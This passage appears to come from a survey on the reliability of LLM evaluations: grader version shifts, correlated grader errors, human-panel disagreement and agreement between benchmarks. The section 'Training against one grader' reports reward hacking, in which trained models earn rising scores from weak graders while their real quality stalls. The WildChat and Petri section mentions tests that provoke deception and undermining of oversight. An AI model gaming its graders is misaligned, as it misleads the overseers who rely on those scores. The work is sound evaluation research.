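| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts are larger than chance would explain. Suppose a model's essays improve by 50 points while its developer switches graders from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. The scores would fall by about 83 points. A developer who kept Sonnet 4.5 would see a rise, so the two developers would disagree about the direction of change even though both graders had marked consistently.

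The shift can occur without a new model. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that changing only the numbers on the rating scale lowered the average score on one benchmark by 7.5 points, with the same grader and the same answers.

Human panels have the same problem. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied reviewers who rated 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent. A second reviewer joined in May and scored about half of each batch from then on. This reviewer's ratings were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer's on the same batches, which by itself would lower the average by about 0.4. The raw scores levelled off, but after Zhang and Esposito corrected for the reviewers' strictness, the agent's reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August. They could make this correction because the first reviewer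 had scored every batch, which let them compare the two reviewers' ratings.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* adds a third kind of change, a loss of resolution, to the changes of offset and order described earlier. In its main experiment, old and new versions of three open models scored the same research proposals, and each update turned out to be mainly of a different kind:

| What changed | Example | Remedy |
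|---|---|---|
| Offset | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6: scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation | Correct for the shift |
| Order | Gemma 3 → 4: stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones | Rescore the old answers |
| Resolution | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2: 93% of proposals got the same score | Don't use the new grader |

The average score can understate the danger of a change of order. Gemma's average hardly moved, but a developer comparing a weak old version scored by Gemma 3 with a weak new one scored by Gemma 4 could see a fall where there was none. With strong versions, the developer could see a false rise. A loss of resolution mostly produces ties. Mistral's new version still wrote different and specific comments on each proposal, so reading them would not have revealed its loss of resolution. The failure also depended on the task, since the same version could still distinguish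 good from bad in code reviews.

The simplest protection is to save every version's answers and rescore the old ones with the new grader, so that one grader scores both versions. This works for changes in offset and order, but not for a loss of resolution, because a grader that gives almost everything the same score will do so for both versions.

If rescoring everything is too expensive, each grader can be calibrated on a fixed sample that people have already marked. Sunkavalli found that calibrating on 100 such essays reduced the false 133-point decline to almost zero on average, and to within 13 points in 95% of trials. Rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect a shift, without measuring it precisely, for four of the five updates, while the smallest needed about 100. But a single correction works only if the grader is equally strict with good and bad work. On two of four sets of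 English essays, the graders were harsher, relative to people, on strong essays than on weak ones, and on another set the pattern was reversed. A constant correction can therefore leave a false change in the scores if the new version writes better essays than the old one.

A developer may lose access to the old grader, as Sunkavalli did when Sonnet 4 became unavailable halfway through the study. A newer grader is not reliably better, either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax models as graders and found no robust gain from one to the next.

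### Graders with the same blind spot

Agreement between two graders is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Kohli would have expected fewer than one such item if their errors had been unrelated. All nine chose the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them.

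The survey-sampling formula for several changes from one release also applies here. The nine models' errors have an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, so their votes are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open models are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. A developer whose nine graders all prefer a new version therefore has much less evidence than nine independent votes would provide.

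Shared mistakes can still cancel when the developer compares versions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula that shows when. Let θ be the share of a version's answers that are right, q₁ the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The version's score is

θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

If q₁ and q₀ are the same for both versions, subtracting the old score from the new one leaves

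measured change = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × real change.

The factor in brackets is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Between those values, the grader understates the change but gets its direction right. Suppose a model improves from 60% to 65%, and the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The score rises from 62% to 65.5%, which is 0.7 times the real gain.

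A grader's scores can show the wrong direction of change when its error rates differ between versions. If the new version's mistakes are easier to spot and the grader accepts only 5% of them, the new score is about 60.3%, so the better version appears to have got worse. Other graders that also spot the new mistakes more easily may show the same false decline.

Fiedler found a real case in which two graders agreed on which model was better and were both wrong, though it compared two different models rather than two versions of one. On a set of biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 did 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5. One grader put Gemma 12.7 points behind and the other put it 11.5 points behind, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. Both graders had scored Gemma too low and Qwen too high. Correcting the scores with error rates measured on only one of the models made Qwen's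 apparent lead even larger. Correcting each model's scores with its own sample of known answers restored the right direction but exaggerated Gemma's lead to between 13 and 15 points.

### Training against one grader

Training a model on a grader's scores is especially likely to make the grader's error rates differ between versions, because it rewards whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers. The grader may then accept a much larger share of the trained version's bad answers than of the original model's.

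Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that models trained against graders that don't reason before scoring kept earning higher scores from those graders while their scores from the reference grader began to fall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when models were trained with a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer) and a weak grader, the training score kept rising while scores from a panel of three stronger graders levelled off.

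Training against a stronger grader did not remove the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of grader errors in training, cites an experiment in which graders that used the rubric preferred the trained version, but graders without it preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The graders using the rubric may have applied its criteria correctly. If a rubric leaves out things that matter, a version can improve on every listed criterion while its answers get worse.

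Fetanat's mathematics results show no sign that training against a grader inflates the gain measured with that grader. The version trained against the smaller language model gained 33.0 points with that grader, 33.2 with the larger one and 32.2 to 32.9 with the programs. Training has less to exploit when a program can compare an answer with a known result. On code, the version trained against the smaller grader did gain more with that grader than with the larger one, but only by two problems.

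One precaution is to measure progress with graders that played no part in the training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses two such graders, from different model families. Models trained with rubric-based rewards scored about 1 point higher on average than comparable models trained with a different reward. Two outside graders are a useful check, but they can't replace human graders because graders' errors overlap so much.

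### When two groups of people disagree

Even human ratings do not always settle which grader is right. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries written by 16 computer systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary on four qualities. Depending on the quality, one language-model grader's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

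One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But the experts' ratings were no better than the grader's at predicting the crowdworkers' ratings, and a grader with 64 times as many parameters was barely better.

The crowdworkers and the experts seem to have responded to different things. The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which article a summary came from, but they differed between systems no more than chance would produce. The system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings. If the 16 systems were successive versions of one model, the crowdworkers' average ratings would rise and fall mostly by chance, and even a perfect grader would agree with them on the direction of change only about half the time.

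Narayanan does not identify the cause of the difference. It may be the procedure rather than the raters, because the experts had a second round in which they could see each other's scores, while the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously.

Averaging a single panel's ratings can hide disagreement as well. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) looked at 400 descriptions of code changes that six people had rated from 0 to 4. On nearly half of them, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. A grader that differs from the panel's middle rating on such an item may still agree with several panel members.

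## Do two different benchmarks agree on which models are better?

Two benchmarks nearly always agree on which of two models is better when the models are far apart in ability, but they often disagree when the models are close, as successive versions usually are. The benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their graders, so a disagreement can also mean that they measure different abilities. Most studies of this question rank many companies' models instead of following one model through its updates, but the calculation is the same. Two benchmarks that put models X and Y in the same order would also agree on the direction of change if a company replaced X with Y.

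### WildChat and Petri

Sheahan and Carroll compared two very different tests of misbehaviour. The first uses WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Fifteen models from four companies each answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. The second is Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or undermining human oversight. The WildChat conversations are more mundane. About two-thirds of those sampled have at most two user messages, and 3% are just a greeting.

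Eleven models had scores on both tests, and the tests ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order (96%). Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.973. If there were no ties, these two figures imply that both reversed pairs involve the same model, which is two places higher on one list than on the other.

Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations and are unsure which is right. A model's behavior in ordinary chats may indicate how it would behave when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary failings, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals, so that both tests measure a model's general quality. Ranking the models on only Petri's most serious scenarios would help, because the second explanation would look much weaker if WildChat predicted that ranking as well as it predicts the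 overall one.

The Petri scores come from a chart in an essay by Jan Leike, and Sheahan and Carroll inferred the names of some unlabelled models from their release dates. Wrong names would probably have lowered the agreement, so the possibility of such errors is not a strong reason to doubt it. The OpenAI judge might also favour OpenAI's models. Replacing that judge with o3 changed the order of only 5 of 105 model pairs, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. The agreement with Petri, which a competitor built, is better evidence against a large bias.

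### Closely related models

WildChat did much worse when Williams and colleagues used it to predict real use. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each continue 100,000 WildChat conversations, then used the results to predict which of two GPT-5-series models misbehaved less often with real users. The predictions were correct 63.9% of the time, better than chance (p = 0.0025) but far below 96%.

| | WildChat against Petri | WildChat against real use |
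|---|---|---|
| Models | 11, from several companies | GPT-5 series only |
| What is ranked | one overall score | each category of misbehaviour |
| Reference | another test | rates among ChatGPT users |
| Pairs in the same order | 96% | 63.9% |

The spread of the models probably explains much of the gap. Leike's chart shows how alignment has changed over time, so a shared trend would put many of its pairs in the same order on almost any test. The GPT-5 models, by contrast, come from one company and appeared within months of each other. Agreement was somewhat better when Sheahan and Carroll widened the group by adding the older o3. They ranked five OpenAI models within each category, and the average rank correlation with real use was 0.57. For normally distributed scores, that corresponds to about 70% of pairs in the same order.

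An overall score is also based on many more incidents than a score for one category. At the real rates, 100,000 conversations would contain about two extremism incidents for GPT-5.1 and one for GPT-5.2, so chance could easily reverse the order.

Finally, real use is harder to match than another test, because people's requests change. WildChat is two to three years older than the traffic it was used to predict, and it contains few tasks in which a model uses tools or works through many steps. Sheahan and Carroll found that prediction errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with such tasks as in the others. Williams and colleagues reduced their typical error from 2.44-fold to 1.75-fold by replaying recent ChatGPT conversations instead of WildChat. All these differences occur together, so the two percentages do not show how much each one matters.

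### Benchmark agreement testing

Developers often check a new benchmark by comparing its ranking of models with that of an established benchmark. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, named this practice benchmark agreement testing and pointed out that it had no standard procedure. The paper's first version, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, analyses over 40 benchmarks and concludes that choices researchers tend to overlook can change the result considerably.

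*Benchmark^2* (2026) proposes a standard based on a benchmark's average Kendall's tau with the other benchmarks in its field. It rates a value above 0.7 as high and one below 0.4 as low. Without ties, a tau of 0.7 means that two benchmarks put 85% of model pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.4 means 70%.

How closely two benchmarks agree depends partly on which models are included. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations. One such benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two correctly.

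The number of models to include is another choice. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compares a ranking of models in multilingual conversation with four other rankings. Five models make ten pairs, and the conversation ranking orders eight of them the same way as LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but only five the same way as BrowseComp, a test of web research. With so few models, reversing one pair changes the agreement by 10 percentage points, and the paper presents its figures as descriptive only.

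The gap between the two models matters as well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of them, and predicted the hidden scores from the rest. They then checked whether the predictions put pairs of models in the right order on each benchmark:

| Gap between the true scores | Pairs in the right order |
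|---|---|
| Any | 83.8% |
| At least 1 point | 86.3% |
| At least 2 points | 88.0% |
| At least 5 points | 92.1% |

The test is a little easier than it sounds, because in some pairs only one of the two scores was predicted. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) also reports that shortened benchmarks agree with the full version more often when the models differ more.

A benchmark identifies the best and worst models more reliably than it orders the models in between, which tend to have close neighbours on both sides. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 models under several evaluation conditions. The standard deviation of a model's rank is at most 0.78 places for the six most stable models, and between 1.30 and 2.57 for the other seven, which are in the middle and lower middle of the ranking. One model adapted for finance moves across nine places.

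Larger benchmarks reduce disagreement only when they measure the same abilities. *STRABLE* (2026), a study of machine learning on tables of data, calculates how often two benchmarks should disagree if each is an independent sample of the same kind of task. The expected disagreement falls exponentially as the benchmarks grow, at a rate that depends only on the two models hardest to tell apart. If the benchmarks measure different abilities, adding tasks makes the disagreement more certain.

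### A general capability factor

If models differed only in a single ability, all benchmarks would rank them the same way, apart from noise. Researchers test this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations between scores. They usually find one large factor on which every benchmark depends. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), for instance, finds that one factor explains 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

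Two benchmarks can still disagree about many pairs of models when a single factor dominates both. Suppose one factor explains 75% of the variance on each benchmark, and the remaining 25% is unrelated between them. The two sets of scores then have a correlation of 0.75. By the arcsine formula for normal variables, the benchmarks put 77% of randomly chosen pairs in the same order and the other 23% in opposite orders.

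The factor that the benchmarks share is partly a time trend. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 leaderboard, using 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance, and release dates explained about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor. Removing the effect of release date from every benchmark lowered the first factor's share to 59.6%, but the size of this drop is very uncertain (95% interval −5 to 33 percentage points).

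Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). According to Zhu, this adjustment reduced the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. By the arcsine formula, agreement on pairs would fall from 72% to 66%. These adjustments also remove real progress, since newer and larger models are usually better. But they come closer to a buyer's choice between two similar models released in the same month.

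It is less clear whether the general factor is weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. The later group contains four models, too few to establish a trend. Zhu's much larger and more recent sample still has one dominant factor.

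Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that some of the variance left after the first factor follows a second factor, with coding and long documents at one end and web research and competition mathematics at the other. Together, the two factors explain over 90% of the variance among models with complete scores. Zhu used the other benchmarks in the set to predict scores on benchmarks of paid professional work and multi-step tool use. The average score on those other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%.

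Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also describes a second component. Models score high on it if they are good at using computers and bad at vision and mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. One deep ability may improve everything at once, or models may have many separate abilities that all improve because customers want them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for separate abilities. If that is right, two benchmarks that have agreed for years could stop agreeing as soon as a developer changed its priorities.

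### Disagreements caused by scoring

Some disagreements come from how the benchmarks turn answers into scores. GSO and SWE-fficiency both test whether AI coding agents can make software run faster. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares their rankings of the same eight submissions. GSO uses the share of tasks on which an agent's code reaches a reference level, while SWE-fficiency uses a harmonic average. The paper keeps each agent's work fixed and changes only the scoring rule:

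| Scoring rule | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark's own | 0.452 | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| GSO's type of rule for both | 0.762 | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| SWE-fficiency's rule for both | 0.238 | 17 of 28 (61%) |

Using the same rule for both benchmarks does not always reduce the number of reversed pairs. GSO's type of rule removes a third of them, but SWE-fficiency's rule increases their number.

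Cybersecurity benchmarks have a similar problem. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that one component explains 95% of the variance in models' scores on a set of tasks. Yet two of the benchmarks rank the same ten models quite differently when the task is to rate how serious a software flaw is (tau of 0.29) or to identify an attacker (0.24). If there are no ties, the two benchmarks put fewer than two-thirds of the model pairs in the same order. The benchmarks have incompatible rules for extracting an answer from a model's text and for recognising different names for the same attacker. As with Methods A and C, large differences between strong and weak models can account for nearly all the variance while the order of similar models remains unstable.

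Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the effect of scoring across 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks because models' scores were too close together or depended too much on the answer format. Among the rest, benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge usually ranked models similarly, often even when they were meant to test different capabilities. Safety benchmarks were less consistent. The correlation between two tests of bias, or between two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, was often near or below zero.

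Whether two benchmarks agreed depended more on their format than on their subject. A benchmark's results for gender bias were closer to its own results for racial bias than to another benchmark's results for gender bias. Benchmarks that used a language model as grader also tended to rank models similarly. After Desai and colleagues controlled for whether two benchmarks shared this feature, having the same subject no longer predicted a higher correlation.

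This suggests that WildChat and Petri may also agree because both use a language model to judge open-ended answers. If such judges tend to give higher scores to the same style of answer, two tests could agree closely even if neither measures serious misbehaviour.

Benchmarks that test language models as graders also disagree about which models are better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 language models as graders. Their kappas fall within 13.5 points of each other on MT-Bench, so small differences decide the ranking, but spread over 60.4 points on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and nineteenth on JudgeBench. The graders' tasks also differ, since they have to match people's preferences on MT-Bench and identify the objectively correct answer on JudgeBench.

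### When one benchmark rises and another falls

Rankings of many models give only indirect evidence about updates, but Xu and Wu directly compared GPT-5.5 with its update, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model did better on SuperGPQA, which tests knowledge, and worse on IFBench, which tests instruction following. Scores reliably rose on about 38 SuperGPQA questions and fell on 22, while on IFBench they rose on about 20 and fell on 40. If rises and falls were equally likely, splits at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time for SuperGPQA and 1% for IFBench, so neither change seems to be due to which questions the benchmark happens to contain. But the loss on IFBench almost disappears under its looser scoring rule, so the model may mainly have become worse at details of formatting.

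Saturation can also make benchmarks disagree. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the best scores over time and estimated that MMLU, a set of exam questions, levels off at about 94%. Near such a ceiling, a better version can easily score slightly lower by chance while clearly improving on a benchmark with more headroom. Ignoring changes within a noise band should remove most of these cases.

If a benchmark's questions have leaked into a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model's score can rise because it has memorized answers, while its score on a newly written benchmark stays flat or falls. It is uncertain how often this reverses a comparison between models. Zhu cites a price index built from benchmark scores, in which removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination shifted the index but left the ranking of models almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998).

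A real trade-off needs a different response because both benchmarks are right. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it still answers harmless ones that look suspicious. Desai and colleagues found a strong tendency for models that did well on one kind to do badly on the other. A developer who made the next version more cautious would therefore expect it to do better on the refusal benchmark and worse on the over-refusal benchmark. They compared different models, so their results do not show how often this happens between successive versions. If it happened at every update, directional agreement would be zero, which is far below the level expected by chance and would suggest that the two benchmarks are closely related.

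### RehearsalBench

Researchers who can choose the models, the reference and the measure of agreement after seeing the results can often find a combination that makes agreement look good. Siddiqui and Perera (2026), in *RehearsalBench*, fixed most of these choices in advance. In their benchmark, language models forecast the effects of changes at simulated bank call centres, such as adding evening staff or introducing an AI voice agent. They wanted to know whether the models that forecast best in the simulation also forecast best for 33 real changes at software teams, government call centres and other workplaces. They disguised the real cases to make models less likely to recognise them.

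They set five criteria before running the benchmark and added the last one below afterwards:

| Criterion | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation across 12 models | at least 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Lower end of its 95% interval | above 0 | 0.50 |
| Lowest correlation with one source of real changes left out | at least 0.4 | 0.73 |
| Lowest correlation with one model left out | at least 0.4 | 0.90 |
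| Evidence that the models differ on real changes | p below 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Correlation without cases whose source a model recognised | at least 0.4 | 0.83 |

The comparison met all six requirements, but some are lenient. The interval for the rank correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.92, so it includes values that would have failed the first requirement. For normally distributed scores, a rank correlation of 0.50 means only about two-thirds of pairs are in the same order. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it accounts for uncertainty from the choice of real changes but treats the ranking from the simulation as exact. The evidence that the models differ at all on the real changes is also weak, and those ranked fourth to eighth have nearly equal scores. Siddiqui and Perera finalized the list of 33 changes only after they had the benchmark results.

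The scoring may also partly explain why the two rankings agree. In both halves of the study, models give a best guess and a range, and they score better when the range is an appropriate width. Models whose ranges were reliable in the simulation also tended to have reliable ranges for real changes (a correlation of 0.78). A model can therefore rank high on both lists because it estimates its uncertainty well, even if its best guesses are ordinary.

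The simulation put 89% of pairs in the same order as the real changes did, compared with 60% for LMArena and 67% for ranking the models by price. The comparison with LMArena was not part of the original plan and leaves out one model, but it suggests that people's preferences among chat answers are a weak indicator of how well a model forecasts the effects of a business decision.

### Different abilities

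When two benchmarks disagree about an update, a developer can first check whether both changes are larger than the noise, then rescore the saved answers with a common rule if the tasks allow it. The developer can also compare each benchmark with others meant to measure the same ability. Desai and colleagues did this for BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes that developers often use to test for bias. BBQ accuracy ranked models in an order closer to that of reasoning benchmarks than to that of other bias tests. The questions describe ambiguous situations in which the right answer is that there isn't enough information, and a model can get them wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning. If a new version gains on BBQ but loses on other bias tests, it may reason better without being any fairer.

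If the benchmarks still disagree after these checks, the model has most likely improved at one thing and got worse at another. In that case, neither benchmark is wrong, and a third cannot settle which version is better. Averaging the scores does not settle it either, because the result depends on the weights. Suppose an update raises the coding score by 4 points and lowers the translation score by 3. With equal weights, the average rises by half a point, but if translation counts twice as much, it falls by about 0.7.
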